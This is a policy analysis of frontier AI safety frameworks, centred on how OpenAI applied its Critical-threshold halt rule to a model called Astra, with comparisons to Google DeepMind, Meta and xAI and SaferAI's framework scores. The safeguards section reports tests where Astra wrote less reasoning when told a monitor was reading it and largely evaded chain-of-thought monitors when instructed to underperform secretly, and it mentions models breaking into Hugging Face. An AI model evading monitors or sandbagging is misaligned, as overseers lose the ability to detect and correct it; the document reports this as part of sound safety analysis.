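The Codex dispute was about a model at High. For models at Critical, OpenAI's instruction in the same table is much blunter: "halt further development". On 1 September 2026, the company announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Some work on Astra had stopped in August while other work continued, so it is unclear whether OpenAI fully complied with the instruction.

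### Two instructions for the same model

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

In the table, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". It makes the same commitment for Critical models in its other two categories (biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement).

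The framework's main text never mentions a halt. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while OpenAI develops a Critical model, and says that such models need "extreme caution". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the framework, also gives only this milder requirement.

The two passages are compatible if the table applies until OpenAI has written down what it takes to develop a Critical model safely, and the main text applies after that. OpenAI would halt development, write the standard, put the safeguards in place and then resume development. A reader who starts from the main text could instead treat the table as advice, because the column containing the halt is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". But the same heading covers the safeguards at High, and in the Codex dispute OpenAI argued about when those applied without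 claiming that they were optional.

It matters which passage has priority because they set different conditions for when OpenAI's obligation ends. A halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, and an outsider could check that it had done so if the company published the standard. The milder duty depends on whether the risk is small enough, which OpenAI decides itself.

No Critical standard existed in April 2025. The framework's appendix lists example safeguards and security controls for models at High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The rule to halt development was therefore there in case the update came late. It resembles the hole that Hubinger wanted each framework to leave for a test nobody knew how to design, except that OpenAI could fill its hole by writing a document. Habryka had made much the same complaint about Anthropic's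 security checklist.

### If a competitor goes ahead

OpenAI's escape clause allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done, say publicly that it is lowering its safeguards, keep them stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

These conditions make more sense at High than at Critical. "Comparable" means comparable to the safeguards OpenAI has committed to, and at Critical it hasn't committed to any specific ones. It is also unclear whether the clause could lift a halt. The clause lets OpenAI adjust the "level of safeguards" it requires, but the halt applies before OpenAI has set that level. If the clause does apply, the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor would restrain it very little when the competitor had no safeguards.

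OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause for Astra, although a competitor had a strong cyber model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. OpenAI would have had to publicly acknowledge using the clause, and its August and September announcements about Astra don't mention doing so. The company said its safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group can consider competitors' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, without disclosing that it did, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos affected the decision.

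### What stopped in August

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, and from the release itself.

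| Date | What happened | Stopped or held back | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that falls short of new security controls | Astra work that meets them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the training pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | Smaller-scale training and tests |
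| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra at Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Release begins | The most advanced cyber functions, for all but a few testers | Other uses of the model |

The two-week pause, the best-known part of this sequence, may have had little to do with the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, but on 18 August it described the pause in the past tense while saying that the largest run "remains on hold". If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI suspected that Astra was at Critical. Axios also reports that OpenAI staff said at a security conference, earlier in the week of 7 August, that the company was slowing its testing while it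 improved security.

OpenAI's explanations vary. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused to strengthen its training systems after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The measures OpenAI took on 7 August are easier to connect to the threshold. It paused Astra work that didn't meet the stricter controls and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests.

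### Whether suspicion was enough

The table applies to a model that "can" carry out the attacks, and doesn't mention one that might. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI covers models it forecasts will reach Critical, but asks only for caution and extra safeguards. On the most natural reading, then, the halt begins when the model is found to be at Critical.

In practice, OpenAI had already gone further at the lower threshold, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had done the same with Astra at Critical, the halt would have begun on 7 August. Anthropic's older policy had explicitly treated a model as having reached a threshold if the company couldn't rule that out.

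OpenAI also has no deadline for making a finding. The Safety Advisory Group decides when to ask for deeper tests of a model that may be near Critical. For Astra, 25 days passed between the first announcement and the second. According to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on the day of the finding that Astra's training was complete. If only a finding triggers the halt, a company can finish training a model while still working out whether the model is too dangerous to develop.

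There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the finding for that reason, and some of the tests it ran were demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which the company's experts gave Astra a web browser's source code, told it to break in, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to attack the public version too, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

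It still wasn't obvious that Astra met the definition. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. A company could have plausibly argued from these results that its model was just below Critical.

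OpenAI declared the threshold reached anyway, which was the cautious choice. But by then the declaration was much less disruptive than it would have been on 7 August, because OpenAI had already trained the model, built its safeguards and restarted its large run. If Karnofsky is right that companies avoid findings whose consequences they can't accept, we would expect a declaration at about that point, although this doesn't show that OpenAI timed it to avoid disruption.

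### What counts as development

OpenAI does not say what "halt further development" covers. It could mean further training of the model that reached Critical, training of its successors as well, or all work on any of these models. In the corresponding sentence of its 2025 policy, Anthropic specified new models at least as capable as the one in question.

Stopping all work would be a bad rule, because development includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and testing whether the refusals hold. Without that work, the company would find it harder to build the safeguards that would let it resume. Halting training also wouldn't have stopped a thief from taking Astra's existing weights on 7 August. OpenAI addressed that danger by encrypting the weights and limiting who could reach them.

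A more reasonable rule would stop any training that makes the model more capable and let safety work continue. OpenAI partly did this. It said its smaller training runs were meant to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. But it decided which other work could continue based on how secure the work was, rather than whether it would make Astra more capable. Some Astra training met the new requirements and continued, and OpenAI didn't say what that training was for.

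The restart on 28 August is harder to reconcile with a halt. OpenAI says the large run is for future versions of Astra, so the company presumably aimed to produce a model at least as capable as the one it rated Critical four days later. If the rule covers only the model that reached the threshold, as OpenAI could argue, the company could avoid any halt by giving the next version a new name.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking measures such as slower releases, "but neither is stopping", and that the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing". That word describes what OpenAI did in August fairly well, but it does not appear in the Preparedness Framework, which has no response between adding safeguards and halting.

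### Whether there was ever a Critical standard

OpenAI could restart development once it had specified a Critical standard. The closest thing to one that it published is a passage in its 1 September post on the safeguards that a model like Astra needs. These safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The passage gives no failure rate, no number of hours that an attacker must spend, and no result that would count as falling short.

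The August post is more concrete about security during development. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring with response deadlines. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. At least someone inside the company could check whether these rules are followed. The rules allow up to an hour between a worrying sign and a pause. That is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to break into an operating system, but long enough for a model to do damage with access it already has.

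OpenAI didn't call any of this its Critical standard. It wrote on 1 September that it had restarted the large run after putting "new safety and security requirements" in place, so it may well have had a fuller internal document. The table requires OpenAI to have "specified" the standard but doesn't mention publishing it, so an unpublished standard would satisfy the wording. Outsiders couldn't check, though, that such a standard existed before 28 August or that the company met it.

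Before the release, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for what the OpenAI system card calls "Astra's public launch". The announcements don't name anyone who approved restarting the large run, though under the framework the decision would have belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen. Outside companies tested Astra's abilities and tried to get past its safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't report that any outsider judged whether development could resume.

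### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

On the strictest reading, OpenAI broke its rule to halt development. The halt would have begun on 7 August, because OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability. It would have covered all training that could make Astra or its successors more capable, and lasted until OpenAI published a Critical standard. OpenAI allowed some Astra training to continue throughout, and it restarted the large run without publishing anything it called a Critical standard.

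A less strict reading would also start the halt on 7 August but accept an internal standard. OpenAI might have complied under this reading, since it paused each piece of Astra work until that work met the new requirements. That depends on when OpenAI finished writing the requirements and whether it meant them for Critical or only for "higher-capability models", the broader phrase it used on 7 August. On 18 August the company was still "implementing" some of the requirements.

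If the halt begins only with a formal finding, OpenAI almost certainly followed the table. It made the finding on 1 September and said the same day that the safeguards were good enough for release, so the halt would have lasted no time. If the main text is the real rule and the table is only advice, OpenAI complied as long as its safeguards were sufficient, which it says they were.

OpenAI's statements support this last reading. The system card describes the framework as requiring "safeguards even for internal deployment", and the 1 September post says Critical requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. None of the company's three posts about Astra's threshold mentions an obligation to halt. OpenAI presented the pauses as sensible steps it had chosen, much as Anthropic had described switching on ASL-3 safeguards as proactive even though its policy required it.

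Fortune reads the text more strictly. It reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, to give the company time to work out further safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) also took Critical to mean "do not train further", and said the company should ideally go back to an earlier version of the model, though he was writing about the thresholds in general, more than a year before Astra. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, was already sceptical of the milder duty in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It called the framework "underspecified" and complained that the sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, complying with the milder duty doesn't prove much.

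The text favours a real halt, because the table's instruction to stop would have no purpose if it could never stop anything.

On timing, though, the wording supports OpenAI's position, because the instruction applies to models that have the ability, not to models that might have it. The company's position is weakest on the large run. By 28 August it had strong reason to think Astra was at Critical, and publishing even a one-page standard before the restart would have taken almost no effort and settled most of the argument.

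Nobody is known to have filed a complaint about Astra like the Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex, possibly because OpenAI had visibly stopped some of its work. A complaint would also face a legal obstacle. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI said there that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation but included internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If the halt is one of those practices, SB 53 may not oblige OpenAI to follow it.

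### How strong the safeguards were

On most readings, much depends on whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's headline figure is that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means the attacks on Astra succeeded 8.5 percent of the time.

OpenAI ran its fixed jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections that surround it in normal use, so an attacker would find the released product harder to break. But other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. The OpenAI system card says that lower scores for those earlier models are therefore to be expected, so Astra's improvement over them might be smaller on fresh attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used in training Astra.

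In tests of the whole system, four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would get past the safeguards without making the model much less capable. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company says it has dealt with them.

The restrictions at release also made a large difference. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a sample attack for a known flaw, compared with 92 percent for vetted security workers in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the initial release as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. So the safety of the public version depends partly on OpenAI's ability to tell honest security researchers from dishonest ones.

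Evidence about what Astra does on its own is more mixed. OpenAI planted tempting targets near some very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that having no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also ran a version in which it instructed Astra to attack the targets. When OpenAI told Astra in the instructions that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote down much less reasoning and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

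Monitoring has become harder too. OpenAI relies on systems that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. When testers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide it, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform secretly. In the test with the planted targets, however, a monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack.

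These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to be deceptive, and OpenAI found that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. They still matter to the halt because monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on when it let development continue. A model that can hide its abilities could also test below a threshold it actually exceeds, and then no rule about what happens above the threshold would help.

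### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework so that it covers training as well as release and better fits future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the document dated from 2023. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company said the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

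OpenAI released Astra under the April 2025 version of its framework and seems not to have published a new version since. The company had said only that it "expected" to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it broke no promise, but it missed the one step that would have given the halt a clear end. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year. Astra was released nearly seventeen months after the April 2025 version, though OpenAI could have reviewed the framework without changing it.

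Writing the standard afterwards lets OpenAI take into account what monitoring costs and which of its security controls failed. But the company has already judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and sold access to the model. A standard that Astra didn't meet would call that decision into question, so OpenAI has a reason to set the standard no higher than what it has already done.

The next case may be in biology, where the table contains the same instruction to halt. A software maker can usually patch a flaw a model has found, but there may be no quick remedy for a new pathogen. Astra was at High in biology and scored below the Critical mark on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that threshold, three of which are new. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical, and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out which abilities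 to test for and which safeguards to consider. If it specifies the biological standard before it needs one, nobody will have to argue about when the halt began.

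## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: three other ways of writing the response

OpenAI has written down an order to halt development, though readers disagree about what it covers. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, includes no such order in the framework it published in April 2026. Meta had one but removed it that month. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok, used to set numerical limits on how its models may behave, but left them out of the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June.

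### Google DeepMind: an alarm below the threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum a model must be able to do to cause severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. The levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift here means help beyond what people had before generative AI. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" or "sufficient".

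Google tests a new model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It fully tests a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. A model could therefore cross a level between two assessments, so Google also sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the levels. These alerts are meant to go off when a model might reach a level before its next full assessment. Google gives no figure for the size of this buffer, although Anthropic once gave one for its own.

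When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, brings in experts "as needed" and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google decides that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold", so Google can respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. Mowshowitz noticed a similar possibility in Anthropic's first policy, and the same defence about false alarms applies here. Google could reassure outsiders by announcing and explaining each change, but it hasn't promised to.

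In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might reach the test thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready. Version 3.1 has no separate rule for that case, so a reader has to infer one from Google's conditions for accepting a model's risk. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the safeguards against misuse must bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", and the weights must be secure enough. The misuse condition applies only to releases outside Google, so the company can keep training a model that has reached the cyber level, and let its staff use it, without any misuse filter. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by employees.

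Competitors can lower both standards. If another company's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this risk creep. Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but may accept a lower one if it matches the security other companies apply to similar models. If every company followed that rule, none of them would have to improve first. OpenAI must publicly announce when it uses its escape clause, but Google has no such duty.

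Google also does not specify who decides, saying only that releases need the approval of "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls its new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, but didn't release it to the public that day. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that trusted cybersecurity defenders got the model first because of its skill in that field, and that Google promised to work on the model's guardrails before a wider release. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google wanted to strengthen defences against misuse and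 prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), monitoring for misalignment, and the closed environments in which the model runs. The defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails.

The pause applied only to general release. Google's engineers were already using Argon for everyday work, which the framework allows. The framework also lets Google give a model to a small number of trusted testers without a full capability assessment, if the governance function accepts the risk.

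Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. For CBRN weapons, it includes separate assessments of the critical level and a new, lower "tracked" level, and a section on whether the model underperformed on purpose. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz says the report is 217 pages long. He didn't think Argon was dangerous enough to raise major alarms, but he found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also noted that Google's summary of its assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

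Unlike Anthropic's old policy, Google's framework generally doesn't explain whether such doubt is enough to trigger a response. Its conditions for a critical level apply when an assessment "indicates" that a model has reached it. Doubt is explicitly enough for only one threshold, a tracked level for models that might evade oversight and undermine human control. Google held Argon back while it worked on safeguards, which was cautious. But press accounts attribute the delay to the model's cyber skills in general and don't connect it to a threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell whether Google was following its framework or making a commercial and political judgement.

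### If Google's models are speeding up their own development

On 30 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August. According to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), he said that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that this self-improvement is driving the recent leap in what Google's models can do. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited it with speeding up model development. He said humans would keep overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control.

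Google has a threshold for almost exactly this. A model reaches the first AI research level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Kavukcuoglu's description meets the first condition. The second depends on how much acceleration counts as "substantial" and which years count as "historical", and Google doesn't define either.

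Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the same phrase and suggests how to measure it. Across several fields, such as mathematics and science, a model would have to saturate new benchmarks (score too high for them to be informative) within six months of their publication. This would have to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks in a field within 18 months. One weakness of this measure is that it depends on how hard people make the benchmarks. But outsiders could apply it to Google's models today, which they can't do with the word "substantially".

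An interview isn't a threshold finding, and the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to describe its progress as fast. But Google says it may judge these thresholds from what it knows about its own progress in speeding up research, as well as from tests, and Kavukcuoglu is one of the people best placed to know about that progress.

If Google found that a model had reached the level, it would need a safety case and internal approval before releasing the model or putting it to "high-risk" internal use, which it defines to include automating AI research. This rule is stricter than the one for weapons and cyberattacks because it covers Google's own use of Gemini to build the next Gemini. But the approval may come too late, because a model reaches this level only after Google has used it to accelerate development. Google can't approve that first use in advance unless the model crosses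 an alert threshold in time.

Google would also have to protect the weights at roughly RAND's third security level, or at another level it considers adequate. It says it aims to inform governments if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

None of this requires Google to pause training. The safeguards against misuse and misalignment are a condition for release and high-risk internal use, but "not further development". Under the framework, only inadequate security would make further training unacceptable, and Google may judge whether its security is adequate by what its competitors do. The acceleration Kavukcuoglu described could therefore require Google to write a long internal argument and protect its weights better, without requiring it to slow down.

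Google sets a second, higher level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on AI capabilities, at about the same cost as the team. Here Google raises its recommended security to RAND's fourth level, though it stresses that the whole industry must adopt that level. The rule on further development stays the same.

### Meta: from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

In an earlier version of its framework, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". This was one of the plainest sentences in any framework, but it relied on an awkward definition. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a path to catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills making a known biological weapon. Meta defines "uniquely enabling" as being "an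 essential controlling factor" in the outcome.

If a Meta model could coach such a group to success but two competitors' models could too, Meta could argue that its own model wasn't essential. That argument would get stronger as more companies reached the same ability. The firm response might therefore never have applied, even to a model that was dangerous by any ordinary standard.

In April 2026 Meta changed both the threshold and the response in its rule. A model now generally reaches the High or Critical threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means only that it is "a material factor". Meta also changed the response at Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response at High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It listed these changes in its change log.

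Meta's new rule is easier to trigger and requires a milder response, but that doesn't necessarily make it worse. If Karnofsky is right that companies avoid findings whose consequences they couldn't accept, Meta's staff should find it easier than before to declare that a threshold has been reached. The change is also smaller than it appears from the labels, because the old rule required Meta to stop only when nobody could mitigate the risk.

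The new text is stricter in places than its heading suggests. A model counts as Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate that risk "in the proposed deployment context". In the second case, Meta has by definition found no adequate safeguards for its planned release, so it has to change the plan or drop it.

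Meta's table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the main text requires working safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the bottom rating. Meta also writes there that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires many people to handle the model. Taken literally, this means active development halts, although the framework no longer uses the word "Stop". OpenAI has a similar mismatch, but its table is the stricter passage.

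Meta's security promise weakens this reading. For models at the Critical risk level, Meta will protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The entry for the High level has no such qualification, so Meta promises less for the more dangerous model.

The new framework governs Meta's Muse models. Three weeks after publishing it, Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) that the model's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* places a version with stronger reasoning within the "moderate or lower risk" threshold when Meta deploys it in Meta AI, based partly on safeguards carried over from Muse Spark.

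Under the framework, though, the ratings describe a model before anyone adds safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* likewise defines High by a model's capabilities. A reader can't tell from a "moderate or lower" rating that counts the safeguards whether the model had reached High without them. This matters because a model at High needs stronger protection for its weights, however well the assistant refuses dangerous questions.

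### xAI: two numbers and no consequence

The framework xAI adopted in December 2025 set two numerical conditions for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The first, on loss of control over AI, was that the model lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second, on weapons, was that it answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry.

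These conditions meet the British government's test of precision better than almost anything in the other frameworks. xAI called them "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which implies that a model that failed them would not be deployed. But the company didn't explain whether it would retrain such a model, delay it or restrict who could use it, nor did it say who would decide or specify any consequence for training. It also allowed that the benefits of some releases "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", giving the example of a model with dangerous cyber skills released only to trusted defenders. That exception is sensible, but the wording is broad enough to cover other failures too.

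xAI had already written in August 2025 that it "may utilize" its thresholds, and the December version kept that phrase. If xAI had released a model that lied in 60 percent of cases, critics would have had trouble showing that it broke a promise, even though they could have proved the score.

The honesty limit had another problem that better drafting wouldn't fix, which was that a dangerous model could pass it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about the August version, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that lies 49 percent of the time under pressure would pass. So would a model that is honest in tests and deceptive elsewhere, which is more worrying. xAI acknowledged that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It defended the limit by saying that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more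 likely, and that it planned to add more thresholds. This explains why xAI measured honesty, but not why it set the limit at one in two.

A fixed limit is also useful only if the test stays the same. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes measuring deception on a modified version of MASK. xAI may have had good reasons for the changes, but a score on different questions can't show directly whether a model met the original limit.

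The biology limit related more directly to the danger it was meant to control, since it measured whether the model gave out restricted information. It was still fairly loose. If a model had a one in 20 chance of answering each restricted question, someone who asked 14 of them would have a 51 percent chance of getting at least one answer. xAI developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but used them internally. It didn't specify whether the limit had to hold against people using jailbreaks.

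xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the version that took effect on 30 June. It now promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". This is a firmer and wider response than before, because it covers development and use as well as release. But xAI no longer publishes a figure that would show when it applies. It refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of danger without setting them out, although it borrows much of its language from the European Union's Code of Practice, which asks for measurable ones. The company may keep such tiers internally.

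So xAI's response is now clear, but it no longer defines precisely what would trigger it. The limit on MASK was weak, so dropping it probably did little harm to safety. But the new rule is harder to break, because xAI promises only to act on its own decision about which risks are acceptable.

Neither version has a cyber threshold, meaning a test result that would make xAI hold a model back. Yet the company's description of the danger changed a lot in six months. In December, outside assessments put its models below a human professional at hacking, and xAI relied on basic refusals. By June, it was writing that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it had added monitoring of its released models to its cyber safeguards.

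### A number with a response attached

Meta's rule for hacking ability comes closest to being precise about both the trigger and the response. Meta first tests the model on simple challenges, each with one target and few defences. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge and passes if any attempt works. If it passes at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High. Meta will then delay the planned deployment until it has finished testing the model on harder, more realistic attacks.

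The trigger is deliberately sensitive. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model that solved a challenge on only about 13 percent of single attempts would reach 75 percent. Many models that reach that level will probably not be dangerous, so the rule will cause some unnecessary pauses in deployment. But each pause ends when the tests do, and the company has a strong incentive to run them promptly. Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment, so the pause can cover internal use too.

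The later steps are less exact. If the harder tests confirm the High rating, Meta may deploy the model once it has "sufficient" safeguards. In Meta's example for biology, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a set of questions that could help someone make a biological weapon, and at least 40 percent of the time against typical jailbreak attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models. A model could give unsafe answers to 60 percent of the attacks and still pass, which seems inconsistent with Meta's promise of "reliable refusal". But the figures are easy to check, and an outsider can object to 40 percent in a way that isn't possible with "an acceptable level".

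The three frameworks are vague in different places:

| What can be vague | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Abilities described in words, with earlier alert thresholds that Google may move | Abilities described in words, plus some test scores | Risk that xAI does not find "acceptable", with no published figure |
| Safeguard | Recommended security levels; Google may choose other safeguards once a model reaches a level | Enough to bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", with example refusal rates | Refusal training, instructions to the model and filters, "as appropriate" |
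| Action | No general release until Google accepts the risk; training may continue if security is adequate | No deployment at High without safeguards; at Critical, limits on development too | No development, release or use unless xAI accepts the risk |
| Timing | Before general release, and before high-risk internal use for the AI research levels | Before deployment; at Critical, before further development | Before wider release, with a full assessment at least once a year |
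| Decider | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named for the final decision |
| Escape clause | Weaker safeguards or security if competitors' are no better, with no duty to announce it | None about competitors, but security at Critical only as far as "commercially practicable" | None about competitors, but xAI decides what is acceptable |

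## Twelve frameworks scored on what they commit companies to do

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are vague about different things, so it is hard to tell which has promised the most. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much twelve companies promised in the frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. The group included Siméon Campos, the harshest critic in the 2023 debate.

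The reviewers scored every company on 65 criteria and published an explanation for each of the 780 scores. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 percent if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 percent if the reviewers saw almost no room for improvement. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria form four groups of equal weight: how a company finds risks, how it decides which are too high, how it reduces them, and how it divides up responsibility.

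| Company | Overall | Responsibility and oversight | Pausing if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 25% |
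| Naver | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% |

The median score is 18 percent. A company that adopted the best-scoring wording from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would get 54 percent. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities. The reviewers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

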